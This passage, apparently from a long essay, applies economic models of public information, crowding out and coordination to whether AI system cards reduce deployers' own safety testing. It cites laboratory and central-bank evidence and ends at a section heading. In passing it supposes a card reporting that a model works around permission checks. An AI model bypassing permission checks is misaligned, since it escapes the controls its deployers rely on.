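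A precise enough card is still worth publishing. If outsiders lose as much as deployers do, the total loss is 0.75 with no card and 1 when the card's precision is 0.5. It falls below 0.75 again once the precision passes two-thirds. As the harm to outsiders grows, this break-even point approaches 2, the precision of the trial that firms would run without a card.

The threshold falls further, to (1 − r)², if outsiders suffer only when firms make the same mistake at the same time. At r = 0.75, that is about 0.06. The threshold is lower because firms' errors cancel out across the industry when there is no card, but not once firms have stopped testing.

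Liability would narrow the gap between deployers' interests and everyone else's. A vendor that has to compensate employees for missed wages has more to lose from a wrong choice, so it will test more with or without a card.

### When each extra test costs more than the last

The result that deployers always gain depends on a constant price per unit of private precision. Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, allows for strictly convex costs, where each extra unit costs more than the one before. Ui proves that more public information is guaranteed to raise deployers' welfare for all values of α and r only if costs are linear. With quadratic costs, where doubling the precision quadruples the cost, a better card can lower deployers' own welfare if r is above 0.75, which is exactly its value in the running example.

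Publication crowds out less of a firm's own testing when costs are convex, meaning that each additional test costs more than the last. A firm that cuts its trial drops the most expensive tests first and keeps those that are cheap enough to be worth running. It therefore saves less money, and the saving may no longer make up for the harm from overweighting the card.

With r = 0.9 and a testing cost of β²/2, each firm buys a precision of 1 when there is no card, and its total loss is 0.60. The worst possible card has a precision of about 0.044, which cuts private precision to 0.73 and raises the loss to 0.64. Any card with a precision above about 0.10 leaves firms better off than no card. If private precision were fixed at 1, that threshold would be 0.8. So when testing costs are convex, a card can hurt deployers, but only slightly, and only when it is very imprecise. Outsiders do far worse.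 With a card precision of about 0.10, where deployers are as well off as with no card, the mean squared error is almost five times what it would be without the card.

In a later paper, Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, describes the cost curve by its elasticity, the percentage by which the price of the next unit of precision rises when precision goes up by 1%. For cost curves with a constant elasticity, the formulas give these thresholds:

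| Elasticity | Deployers' welfare can fall if r is above | Accuracy can fall if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant price) | Never | 0 |
| 1 (quadratic costs) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Extremely high (trials almost fixed) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A steeper cost curve is therefore better for outsiders and worse for deployers. If testing has a constant price, publication reduces accuracy whenever deployers want to match each other, even slightly.

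Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2014), in *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, studied the same problem for a much wider range of payoffs. They show that firms can use their evidence in the way that is best for society and still gather the wrong amount of it. Suppose every vendor suffers when the industry's arrangements vary widely. A more accurate trial would bring a vendor's choice closer to everyone else's, but the vendor ignores the benefit to the others and tests too little. In slides also titled *Information Acquisition and Welfare*, which discuss an early version of the paper, Szkup (2012) reports that in the beauty contest a slightly better card harms deployers only when α/β is below (1 − r)[2r − 1 − 2(1 − r)/λ], where λ is the elasticity. Without the last term, this is Morris and Shin's threshold for fixed trials.

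A developer is unlikely to know its deployers' testing costs. Ui's 2022 paper considers a publisher who judges each level of precision by its worst outcome across all convex cost curves. By that standard, more precise publication is always better, and Ui's general theorem gives the same result when outsiders' losses are included. In the worst case, testing costs so much that deployers do none, so a more precise card can only help. This is a good reason to consider deployers who can't test, but it doesn't show that publication is best when most deployers can.

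### When firms can choose exactly what to learn

In the models above, a firm can choose the size of its trial but not the design. In reality, the payroll firm can read the card first and then design a test around whatever it still wants to know. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) lets firms design any test, at a cost proportional to the uncertainty it removes. Ui measures uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory, so halving the variance of a firm's error costs the same whatever the initial variance.

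Ui also examines how the card changes the total information firms have from the card and their own tests. If firms don't care what others do, they cut their own testing by exactly as much information as the card adds, so the total stays the same. A more precise card reduces the total when firms' choices are complements and increases it when they are substitutes. Vendors searching the same open-source libraries for holes are making substitute choices, so they would end up better informed.

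Crowding out is also much stronger under Ui's cost measure than with a constant price. With a constant price, firms in the running example that would have run 800 jobs stop testing when the card is worth 200 jobs. Under Ui's measure, with r still at 0.75, a card worth about 67 jobs is enough to end private testing. If the card is worth between 50 and 67 jobs, there is more than one equilibrium, and firms may test a good deal or not at all, depending on whether other firms test.

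Yet in this model publishing nothing is never the best policy. Firms that know almost nothing must halve their uncertainty many times and pay each time, so even an imprecise card saves them a lot. The theorem holds for almost any quadratic measure of social benefit, including one that counts harm to outsiders, but it requires firms to start with very little public information. Svensson's point that people always have some therefore applies here too. If r is above about 0.38, a more precise card can still lower deployers' own welfare over part of the range, although a perfectly precise card would be best for them.

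### Could a card lead to more testing?

In some models, public information also leads people to gather more of their own. *The Crowding-In Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* (Aoyagi, 2025) describes a trader whose orders are large enough to move the price of an asset. Market makers, who set the price, watch those orders for hints about what the trader knows. When they have a good public signal, they pay less attention to the orders, so the trader can buy or sell more without moving the price as much. This makes better private information worth more to the trader. If the asset's value is uncertain enough at the start, the trader gathers more private information as the public signal improves, up to a point, and then gathers less.

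Aoyagi notes that this effect disappears when traders are too small to move prices, and few payroll vendors could move anything comparable. Rivals who watch a vendor and copy it are loosely equivalent to market makers. If a good card made them less watchful, a vendor that had found a safe way to run an overnight agent might keep its lead for longer and have more reason to look for the next one. But this seems very unlikely to outweigh the other reasons to cut testing.

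Other models of crowding-in fit deployers better. Aoyagi cites work by Cheynel and Levine, among others, in which private information helps traders interpret a public signal. The payroll firm is in that position when it reads that the model sometimes works around permission checks, because only a trial on its own system will show whether its checks would hold. *Public Disclosure, Private Information Acquisition, and Complementarity*, a working paper about markets where people have more reason to gather information when others do, also finds that disclosure can increase private information-gathering, particularly when uncertainty is high. Ui's model of flexible testing also has an equilibrium in which firms test little, but test more as the card improves. That equilibrium is unstable, however, because if firms tested slightly more than it requires, each would want to test more still.

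A warning can increase testing even when a firm doesn't care about its rivals. This can't happen in the models with bell-curve errors, where a card reduces uncertainty by the same amount whatever it contains. Suppose an overnight agent would save the payroll firm $50,000, a serious fault would cost it $500,000, and a $10,000 trial would reveal any fault. If the firm thinks the chance of a fault is 1%, the trial is worth only $4,500, so the firm runs the agent untested. If a warning in the card raises that chance to 30%, the firm would no longer run the agent untested, and the trial is worth $35,000, so the firm pays for it.

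A card that is usually reassuring but occasionally contains a warning could therefore increase testing among firms that would not otherwise have tested, but its reassurances will reduce testing among firms that would have tested anyway. The effect also depends on how specific the warning is. If the card reports that the model works around broken permission checks, the payroll firm can include one in its trial, but it can't do much with a change in an overall risk rating.

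Publication can also make testing cheaper if the developer releases its test designs and software along with the results. But in the running example, a card with a precision of 0.25 would have to come with materials that cut the cost of testing by about 70% just to keep the mean squared error at 0.5. Firms that reuse the developer's tests will also copy any mistakes in them.

### Which cost curve fits deployers?

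No published study appears to have measured how deployers' testing costs rise as their tests become more precise, but the kinds of test available to the payroll firm give a rough idea.

Each unit of precision costs about the same for the first few hundred old jobs. The unit cost eventually rises, because old jobs differ from future ones and adding more of them doesn't remove that error. If the old jobs are unrepresentative in a different way at each firm, the cost of precision becomes convex. With r at 0.75, the elasticity exceeds 1 when this kind of error makes up more than a third of the trial's error variance, and a slightly better card can then harm deployers themselves. Red-teaming probably has convex costs too, because a skilled tester finds the obvious ways to hijack an agent on the first day but may need weeks to find the next one.

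Set-up costs, by contrast, make crowding out stronger. Before running any jobs, a firm has to build a sealed copy of its systems and decide what counts as a good answer. The average cost of a unit of precision therefore falls as the trial gets larger, so the firm runs either a substantial trial or none. In the running example, a card with a precision of 0.4 would leave each firm running 160 jobs, with a mean squared error of 1.7. If setting up the trial costs more than running those jobs, firms will drop it and the error will rise to 2.5. Ui likewise notes in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure* that crowding out is stronger when each extra unit of precision costs less than the one before.

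The firm can reuse most of this set-up when the next model comes out, perhaps ten weeks later. A firm that has already built a test system will probably keep testing, no matter what the card contains. The greater risk is that a new deployer reads a mildly reassuring card and never builds a test system, so it can't check later models without the expense of building one.

The payroll firm would not have run its own tests for biological-weapons capability anyway, so publishing a result does not reduce its testing. If existing public information has a precision of 0.05 and r is 0.75, the firm does no testing whenever c is 25 or more, a hundred times its value in the running example. Any independent evidence in the card then makes the firm's choice more accurate, which also benefits outsiders.

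A drug company that already employs biologists, by contrast, can run tests that hardly any other deployer could, and a vague card might lead it not to run them. The models above treat all firms as identical, but *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025) shows that differences between members of a network can be enough to turn a gain from information into a loss, or the reverse. A card could help a thousand payroll firms that know nothing about pathogens and still do harm overall if it stopped the few capable deployers from finding a fault that the developer had missed.

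## What happens when the choice is simply to adopt a model or not?

The payroll firm can adjust how much it lets a model do, but a vendor either rebuilds its product around Fable 5.1 or doesn't. Suppose adoption is worthwhile only if the model is safe enough and enough other vendors adopt it too, since common use brings shared tools, quicker fixes and cheaper audits. A small change in the card can then move almost the whole market, whereas in Morris and Shin's beauty contest it changes choices only slightly.

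### A hurdle that vendors clear together

Let h, the hurdle, be the share of vendors that must adopt the model for adoption to be worthwhile. A more dangerous model has a higher hurdle because it needs more shared monitoring and more repaired faults before it is worth using. If h is zero or less, adoption is worthwhile even for a lone vendor. If h is above 1, adoption isn't worthwhile even if every vendor adopts.

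Adopting costs c, a number between 0 and 1. It returns 1 if the share of adopters reaches h and nothing otherwise. Staying out costs and returns nothing, so a vendor adopts if it thinks the chance of the share reaching h is above c. *Regime Change Global Games with Heterogeneous Players and Continuous Actions* (Guimarães and Morris, 2005) starts from the same game, with investors in place of vendors.

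Suppose it is common knowledge that h is 40%, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. If vendors expect each other to adopt, they all adopt and gain. If they expect each other to stay out, nobody adopts, because a lone adopter would lose c. Either expectation would prove correct, and nothing about the model determines which one vendors will hold. Economists call this multiple equilibria.

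In a global game, each player instead sees a slightly different signal of the state. Morris and Shin survey the theory, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme began in 1993, in *Global Games* (2000). Here the signal is the vendor's own trial result. A vendor whose trial puts the hurdle far below zero will adopt regardless of what the others do. A vendor whose trial puts it slightly higher knows that many others may have results low enough to adopt regardless, so it adopts too, and then so do vendors with slightly higher results still. The same reasoning works downwards from vendors whose trials put the hurdle far above 1, who will not adopt whatever the others do. With no public signal, the two chains of reasoning meet at a single cutoff, and each vendor adopts if its trial puts the hurdle below that cutoff.

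A vendor exactly at the cutoff has no idea how its result ranks among the others, so it considers every share of adopters from 0 to 100% equally likely. If h\* is the highest hurdle that vendors can clear, this vendor believes the probability that enough others adopt is 1 − h\*. It is indifferent between adopting and not adopting when this probability equals c, so h\* = 1 − c. If c is one half, adoption succeeds when the hurdle is below 50% and fails when it is above.

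This remains true however accurate the trials are. Vendors may know the hurdle almost exactly, but a vendor whose result is right at the cutoff still can't tell whether most of the others had better or worse results.

### When does one outcome remain?

A system card changes this, because it tells vendors something about one another. Let y be the hurdle that the card implies, with precision α, and let β be the precision of each trial. With c at one half, a vendor at the cutoff x\* must have a best estimate of exactly h\*:

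(αy + βx\*)/(α + β) = h\*

When the true hurdle is h\*, the share of vendors whose trials come out below x\* must also be exactly h\*:

h\* = Φ(√β(x\* − h\*))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Solving the first equation for x\* and substituting it into the second gives

h\* = Φ((α/√β)(h\* − y))

As h\* rises from 0 to 1, the left side rises at a rate of 1. The right side rises at a rate of at most α/√β times 1/√(2π), the height of the bell curve at its peak. If that product is no more than 1, the two sides are equal only once, whatever the card implies. If it is more than 1, there are some values of y, such as one half, for which they are equal three times. The condition for a single equilibrium is therefore

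α ≤ √(2πβ)

Angeletos and Werning show in *Crises and Prices* that the same condition holds for any c. Guimarães and Morris state it in terms of errors, requiring the standard deviation of the private signal to be at most √(2π), or about 2.5, times the variance of the public signal.

Since h is a share of vendors, both errors are in percentage points of the market. Suppose a vendor's trial typically misjudges the hurdle by 20 points, so β is 25. There is then a single equilibrium as long as α is no more than about 12.5, which corresponds to a card with a typical error of 28 points. A card with an error of 30 points therefore leaves a single equilibrium, but a card with an error of 20 points, as accurate as a single vendor's trial, can allow more than one. The table gives the share of vendors that adopt when the true hurdle is 50% and c is one half.

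| Hurdle the card implies | Adopters if the card's error is 30 points | Adopters if the card's error is 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 48% | 84% | Nearly all or almost none |
| 52% | 16% | Nearly all or almost none |
| 65% | Almost none | Almost none |

(The third solution in the middle rows is unstable, because a small change in what vendors expect would push them to one of the other two.)

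In the beauty contest, the ratio of α to β determines whether a better card helps. Here the size of the errors also matters. If the errors of the trial and the less accurate card were both halved, to 10 and 15 points, the ratio would stay the same but the market would have two stable outcomes. With a trial error of 10 points, the card's error would have to be at least 20 points for the market to have only one stable outcome.

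A real card gives test scores, and vendors have to work out for themselves what the scores imply about the hurdle. Nobody appears to have measured either error in these units. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this problem among the criticisms of the theory, because its predictions depend on the relative precision of signals that outsiders may be unable to identify in real life. It would therefore be unwise to assume that any particular market has only one outcome.

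### How a small change moves the market

With the less accurate card, there is one equilibrium, but adoption is very sensitive to the hurdle the card implies. When that hurdle falls from 52% to 48%, adoption rises from 16% to 84%, and a failure becomes a success. The four-point change is much smaller than the card's typical error of 30 points. If each vendor updated its estimate of the hurdle but assumed that the others would act as before, adoption would rise only from 48% to 52%.

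The rest of the change comes from vendors anticipating one another, as in the beauty contest. Morris and Shin measure this effect with a "publicity multiplier". They work out how much a player's private signal would have to change to offset a change in the public one, then divide that by the change needed if the player cared only about the state. The multiplier is largest just before a second stable outcome appears, and this example, where it is about 23, is close to that point. With a card error of 40 points, the same change would raise adoption only from 44% to 56%.

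With the more accurate card, a small change in the hurdle it implies can cause a large change in adoption. Nearly all vendors or almost none may adopt when the card implies a hurdle between about 35.5% and 64.5%. Suppose the true hurdle is 30% and the card implies 36%, but vendors have settled on staying out, so fewer than 1% adopt. If a new card implies 35%, staying out is no longer an equilibrium, and nearly everyone adopts. A developer that changes a headline risk rating from "very low" to "low" could easily move the implied hurdle by more than one percentage point.

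### Good and bad jumps

Publishing a card can make a useful model succeed when it would otherwise fail. If the true hurdle is 55% and there is no card, only 40% of vendors adopt, and they all lose money. If the less accurate card implies a hurdle of 48%, then 78% adopt and make a profit. The card is 7 points too optimistic, but vendors gain from the error because it raises adoption above the true hurdle. The more accurate card can help without any error. If the true hurdle is 60% and the card correctly implies 60%, there is an equilibrium in which nearly everyone adopts and profits, whereas without a card only 31% would adopt and they would fail. But there is also an equilibrium in which almost nobody adopts, so the card makes the good outcome possible without guaranteeing it.

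Whether more precise public information helps adoption therefore depends on how favourable the information is. Szkup and Trevino (2015), in *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, prove a general version of this result for investors who succeed only if enough of them invest. More precision raises the chance of success when the public information is favourable enough and lowers it when the information is unfavourable enough.

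The same mechanism can make vendors reject a model that they could safely use. Suppose the true hurdle is 40%. Without a card, 69% of vendors would adopt the model and profit. If the more accurate card implies a hurdle of 65%, the only equilibrium is for almost every vendor to stay out. A card with a typical error of 20 points would overstate the hurdle by at least 25 points about one time in ten.

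Vendors can also adopt an unsafe model together. If the hurdle is 105%, adoption loses money even when everyone adopts. But if the card implies a hurdle of 60%, there is an equilibrium in which 92% of vendors adopt anyway. Only about one card in 80 would be that far wrong. Harm is more likely to come from a model whose true hurdle is 60%. Vendors profit from it once they have all adopted it, while their customers bear losses that no vendor counts. A perfectly accurate card would not prevent this, because h measures only whether adoption pays for vendors.

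*Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* (2023) gives an example in which players don't know how accurate their signals are and judge each action by its worst case. Staying out is then the only reasonable choice, although both outcomes would be possible if the players knew their signals were worthless. A card that leaves its own accuracy unclear might therefore deter cautious vendors more than one they know to be poor.

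### Public information that vendors create

Withholding the card wouldn't guarantee a single outcome either. Angeletos and Werning describe a "talk show" on which a few randomly chosen people tell everyone else what they privately know. If one payroll vendor presents its trial at an industry conference, the rest of the industry gets a public signal as precise as a trial. With trial errors of 20 points, this makes two outcomes possible, just as the more accurate card does. One such talk has this effect whenever trial errors are below about 40 points. More accurate trials make the problem worse, because what vendors reveal about them is more accurate too. Angeletos and Werning find the same pattern when everyone sees a noisy measure of how many others are acting, such as a published adoption figure.

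Past attempts are also public information. In *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007) let players try repeatedly. Applied to vendors, a failed wave of adoption shows everyone that success requires more adoption than that wave achieved. No new wave is possible until vendors have learned enough from new trials to outweigh the evidence of that failure. The market then alternates between quiet periods, when mass adoption can't happen, and periods when it could happen but may not. Public news can start either kind of period. How dangerous the model is may determine whether vendors eventually adopt it, but not when, or after how many failures.

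### Copying without any wish to match

Vendors could also make the same choice because they learn from each other's decisions, even if none of them gains from matching the others. In an information cascade, people act in sequence, see what earlier people did but not what those people knew, and eventually ignore their own evidence.

Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each vendor's trial gives the right answer two times in three. Vendors decide one after another, and follow their own trial when the evidence is balanced. If the first two both adopt, the third can infer that both had good results. Even if its own result is bad, the evidence is two to one in favour, so it adopts. The fourth vendor learns nothing from the third's decision, since the third would have adopted either way, so it is in the same position and also adopts. Every later vendor does the same, and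 nobody can infer their trial results from their decisions. If the first two vendors disagree, their results cancel out and the process starts again with the next two.

A cascade of this kind settles on the wrong choice 20% of the time, however many vendors follow, whereas pooling the results of a hundred trials would almost never give the wrong answer. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024) review three decades of research on such processes in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, and note that cascades can block learning completely and that mass behaviour is fragile. In this example, a thousand adoptions are based on only two trials. A later, unfavourable card that is right 80% of the time would cancel those two results, and the next vendors would go back to following their own trials.

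A card published at the start can do harm instead. If it is right 70% of the time, it is slightly better evidence than any single trial, so the first vendor follows it whatever its own trial shows, and so does every later vendor. The industry is then wrong 30% of the time, up from 20% without a card. Morris and Shin pointed out in 2002 that noisy public information causes valuable private information to be lost both in cascades and in their own game, but for very different reasons. In a cascade, the vendors' trials stop mattering because other vendors can't see the results, so publishing the results would help even if vendors had no interest in matching each other's choices.

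### Which one is happening?

The two explanations predict different timing. In a global game, vendors move almost simultaneously, soon after public news, including those that can't see what others have done. Angeletos and colleagues contrast these sudden, synchronised moves with the "snowballing" of herding models, where each decision encourages the next. In a cascade, adoption should build up after the first few visible decisions, and a vendor that hasn't heard of them should still be relying on its own trial.

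Dates of adoption alone won't show which mechanism is at work, because a card can also start a cascade on the day it comes out. The two mechanisms may also operate together. In the model in *Coordination and Social Learning*, people learn from what others do and overreact to what they have learned because they want to coordinate. Romano, in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, observes that without data on traders' private beliefs, researchers struggle to separate the causes of herding in financial markets.

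To study AI deployers, a researcher would need to know each vendor's trial result and the dates when the vendor finished its trial, read the card, learned of others' decisions and made its own. The most useful cases would be those in which many vendors adopt a model for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, an investment firm that owns twenty payroll companies might order them all to use one model to save money. This would give the remaining vendors a reason to adopt the model if they want to match the others, but not if they are only looking for evidence about it.

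The return of Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 may be a similar test, because customers all regained access at the same time and had little new evidence about how the model behaved. Anthropic's usage records could show whether customers came back immediately, as vendors who trusted their own trials would, or waited until others in their industry had returned.

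## Do people and firms respond to public information as the theory predicts?

Economists have tested Morris and Shin's theory mostly on students, who play versions of the beauty contest in a laboratory for small sums of money. The students favour the public signal, but usually by less than the theory predicts. When the public signal is poor, however, they rely on it far too much, and this is the case in which publication is most likely to do harm. Studies of banks and bond markets are closer to real decisions, but they can rarely separate a wish to match others' actions from ordinary learning from the information. There is almost no direct evidence on AI deployers.

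### Matching a partner

Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, recruited 288 people in Strasbourg, mainly students, and paired them at random in every round. Each round, a computer drew a secret number between 50 and 450. Both partners saw a shared hint within 10 of the number, and each also saw a private hint within the same range. Each then chose a number and lost points based on its squared distance from the secret number and from their partner's choice. Cornand and Heinemann set r by changing how much each distance counted.

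The two hints were equally accurate, so someone who cared only about the secret number should have weighted them equally. The table shows the average weight on the shared hint. For games of ten or more rounds, the average uses only the later rounds. The control sessions had the same payoffs, but participants played the pure matching game (r = 1) last instead of second.

| r | Equilibrium weight | Weight in the main sessions | Weight in the control sessions |
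|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Participants gave the shared hint more weight as r rose, as the theory predicts, but the increase was too small. At r = 0.5, they moved only a fifth to a third of the way from equal weighting to the equilibrium, and 30 rounds of practice brought them no closer. Even at r = 1, when the secret number no longer mattered and partners could have matched perfectly by copying the shared hint, they gave their private hints about a fifth of the weight.

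Solving the equilibrium formula for r gives the value that would have produced these choices. When the payoffs had an r of 0.5, participants behaved as if it were between 0.13 and 0.21. If payroll vendors behaved the same way, a vendor with a fairly strong reason to match its rivals would still rely mainly on the evidence about the model.

The experiment tests how people respond to the signals, not whether publication makes them worse off. Both partners lost points when their choices differed, so matching benefited the pair, unlike in Morris and Shin's beauty contest.

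### How many rounds of guessing?

The equilibrium requires endless rounds of guessing about other people's guesses, but most people stop early. Cornand and Heinemann describe this with levels of reasoning. A level-1 player ignores the partner and chooses their own best estimate. A level-2 player chooses the best reply to a level-1 partner, a level-3 player chooses the best reply to a level-2 partner, and so on. At r = 0.5, a level-1 player should put a weight of 0.5 on the shared hint, a level-2 player 0.625 and a level-3 player about 0.66, which is close to the equilibrium. Most groups' weights fell between those of levels 1 and 2.

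Participants may also have underestimated how much the shared hint revealed about their partner's beliefs. Cornand and Heinemann asked them to predict their partner's estimate of the secret number, a task in which the correct weight on their own private hint was 0.25. Participants who did this before playing any matching games gave it a weight of 0.43, and those who did it afterward gave it 0.28. In the working paper, Cornand and Heinemann calculate that this mistake is too small to explain the choices by itself. The abstract of the 2013 version describes the low weights on the shared hint as a sign of this mistake and doesn't mention levels of reasoning.

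The welfare result changes when players stop reasoning early. Cornand and Heinemann put level-2 players into Morris and Shin's original game and proved that a more precise public signal always brings these players' choices closer to the truth. Level-2 firms don't expect others to rely too heavily on the card, so they rely on it less. The table applies the same reasoning to the running example, with r at 0.75 and a trial precision of 1. Without a card, the mean squared error is 1.

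| Precision of the card | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

A better public signal can again hurt players who reason one step further, at level 3, though only slightly. Cornand and Heinemann tried many values and found this harm only when r was above 0.6 and private information was at least five times as precise as the public signal.

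It is hard to know which column fits deployers. A payroll vendor has months to decide and employs people to predict what competitors, auditors and large customers will do, so it may reason further ahead than a student who has a few minutes to decide and a few euros at stake. But it may have nobody whose job is to think about how rivals read system cards.

### A poor signal gets too much weight

The public and private hints in Strasbourg were equally accurate, but the theory predicts harm when the public signal is much less accurate than private ones. *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest* (Cornand and Baeriswyl, 2014) tested that case with 108 participants in Lyon, in groups of six. The private hint was always within 10 of the secret number, while the public hint could be within 5, 10 or 20 of it. Halving the range of the error makes a hint four times as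 precise. In every round, participants first gave their best estimate of the secret number, then made a choice in a beauty contest. The coordination weight was 0.85 for 72 of them and 0.5 for the other 36.

| Public hint within | r | Weight its accuracy warrants | Weight in participants' estimates | Equilibrium weight in the contest | Actual weight in the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
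| 5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

The middle rows look reassuring for a publisher. When the hints were equally accurate and r was 0.85, participants behaved as if r were about 0.67. If deployers did the same at every level of accuracy, a card would need only a third of the trial's precision, instead of 70%, to be better than no card.

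In the bottom rows, however, participants gave the poor hint much more weight than even the equilibrium predicts, which no number of levels of reasoning can explain. They had already misjudged the hint when they were only estimating the secret number, and the wish to match then added to the mistake.

If the variance of the private hint's error is 1, the poor public hint's is 4. A rough calculation that applies the average weights to every round then gives a mean squared error of 1.64 at r = 0.85 and 1.19 at r = 0.5, compared with 1 if there were no public hint. In Morris and Shin's equilibrium, publishing can never be worse than not publishing at r = 0.5. People who misjudge accuracy can therefore lose from a poor card even when their wish to match is too weak to do harm by itself. Underusing a good hint does almost no harm, because a wide range of weights gives nearly the same error.

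Part of the effect may come from the experiment's design. Participants could choose only numbers between their two hints, so careless clicking would have pulled the average weight towards one half, making good hints look underused and poor ones overused. Many participants did choose the exact middle. But carelessness can't easily explain a weight of 0.61, and participants had more to lose from mistakes with the poor hint than with the good one. Cornand and Baeriswyl also cite an unpublished experiment by Dale and Morgan (2012), in which people likewise gave an inaccurate public signal too much weight and did worse as a result.

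Cornand and Baeriswyl suggest that it may be better to withhold inaccurate information entirely, since people overweight it even when they aren't trying to match others. That goes too far for people who aren't trying to match, because with the weights from the simple estimates, the error in the same rough calculation is about 0.93, slightly lower than with no public hint.

Deployers have a harder task than these participants, who knew the exact range of each hint's error, because no system card gives such a range for the model's danger. If the payroll firm treats a test of doubtful relevance as moderately good evidence, it will make the same mistake and be less likely to notice.

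### Where people look, and what they stop buying

A deployer also has to decide how carefully to read the card and how carefully to study its own trial. In *Double overreaction in beauty-contests with information acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) gave 144 participants in Strasbourg a fixed amount of attention to divide between two sources. The first contained an error shared by all participants and a personal reading error that disappeared if a participant gave the source full attention. The second contained only personal error, which shrank with attention but never disappeared.

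In theory, participants with no wish to match each other should have ignored the first source when dividing their attention, and those with a strong wish to match (r = 0.85) should have given it all their attention, because a shared mistake does less harm to people who want to agree. Participants actually gave it 33% of their attention when matching didn't matter and 76% when it did. Its weight in their choices rose from 0.37 to 0.64, about 44% of the predicted rise from 0.25 to 0.87. Roughly half of the shortfall came from how participants divided their attention, and the rest from how they then used the information.

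A safety engineer at the payroll firm with one free week faces a similar choice. If the firm cares about matching the industry, the engineer will probably spend more of that week on Anthropic's card and less on the logs from the firm's own trial. The experiment doesn't show whether the firm would pay for fewer trials, because participants gained nothing by using less of their attention.

*Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information* (Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011) models a market in which traders can pay for private information about future monetary policy. When the central bank reveals more, traders may cut their own research so much that the market predicts policy less well, even if the bank's information is more precise than theirs. In the model, the bank should disclose less than it knows when its information is of intermediate precision. Svensson's claim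 that a public signal is always worth having if it is as precise as private ones therefore doesn't apply to this market.

*Central bank communication and crowding out of private information* describes a laboratory market, closely based on the model, in which traders bought less private information as public information improved. The market's predictions also got worse where traders cut back fastest. This supports the direction of the effect in the crowding-out formula, but not its size. Nobody has tested whether a card worth 100 old programming jobs would lead the payroll firm to run 400 fewer. Traders can also learn from a market price what others have found, whereas payroll vendors see little of one another's results.

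### Recommendations in public and in private

When the choice is only whether to adopt, the sender may care which option people choose. In *Persuading an audience*, Ziegler (2023) had 432 participants decide in pairs whether to invest. Investing paid more than the safe option only if conditions were good, which they were half the time. In one version, investing paid more if the partner also invested. In the other, it paid less if the partner also invested, as when two vendors search the same code for vulnerabilities.

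A computer recommended whether to invest, based on the actual conditions. It always recommended investing when conditions were good. It also sometimes recommended investing when they were bad, and participants knew how often. With public messages, both partners received the same recommendation. With private messages, neither partner could see the other's recommendation, and the computer never recommended investing to both partners when conditions were bad.

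In theory, public messages encourage investment better than private ones when partners want to match, and private messages do better when partners would rather differ. When investing together was more profitable, public messages raised investment by 9 percentage points, more than predicted. When investing alone was more profitable, the theory predicted that private messages would do better by about 4 points, but the two did equally well.

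Ziegler gives two reasons why public messages had a strong effect. People responded more erratically to private messages, perhaps because they had to work out what their partner had heard. Also, people who received bad advice along with their partner did not invest less afterwards, but those who received it in private did, apparently because they minded being singled out.

In a second experiment, with 360 participants, people replaced the computer as sender and earned money whenever a receiver invested. They chose public messages in 55% of rounds, and more often when receivers wanted to match each other's choices. Senders most often chose the plan that would earn them the most at the receivers' expense, and those who departed from it tended to recommend bad investments even more often.

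A developer that sells access to its model also gains when deployers adopt it, so a public statement that the model is safe could be a powerful sales tool as well as a source of information. But the receivers in Ziegler's experiment knew exactly how often the sender would mislead them. Deployers don't know this about a developer, and they can run their own trials, which the receivers could not. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to hearing the same message as others than of how much they would trust a system card.

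### Central banks

*Central bank transparency private information and the predictability* reports results from markets where professionals trade with real money, and they point the opposite way from those of the laboratory market. New communication policies at the US Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s and mid-2000s brought futures-market expectations closer to the bank's later actions, even after a correction for changing risk premiums. Across 24 countries, higher scores on an index of central-bank transparency were associated with more accurate forecasts of money-market interest rates and less volatile rates.

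This is good evidence that publication helped people predict interest rates, but crowding out may still have occurred. Forecasters may have done less research of their own and still ended up better informed because the bank's information was so good. Countries also choose how transparent to be, and a government that makes its central bank more open may make policy steadier at the same time.

Central bank statements do not always help. Cornand and Heinemann cite a study by Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2007) of how markets responded to statements by members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. It found that imprecise public information made the committee's later decisions harder to predict. This finding is closer to Morris and Shin's warning, although conflicting statements could confuse even investors who had no wish to match one another.

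Announcements about future interest rates also seem to move the economy less than standard models predict. Baeriswyl and colleagues think their experiment may help explain this, since people who pay too little attention to an announcement, or who reason only a step or two ahead, respond weakly to it. Busy deployers could easily do both with a system card of more than two hundred pages.

The 24-country result supports publishing planned changes to safeguards more strongly than publishing risk ratings. A central bank is partly announcing its own decisions, as a developer does when it publishes planned changes to safeguards, whereas a developer's risk rating is an estimate that nobody can check against a true figure.

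### Stress tests, ratings and loan records

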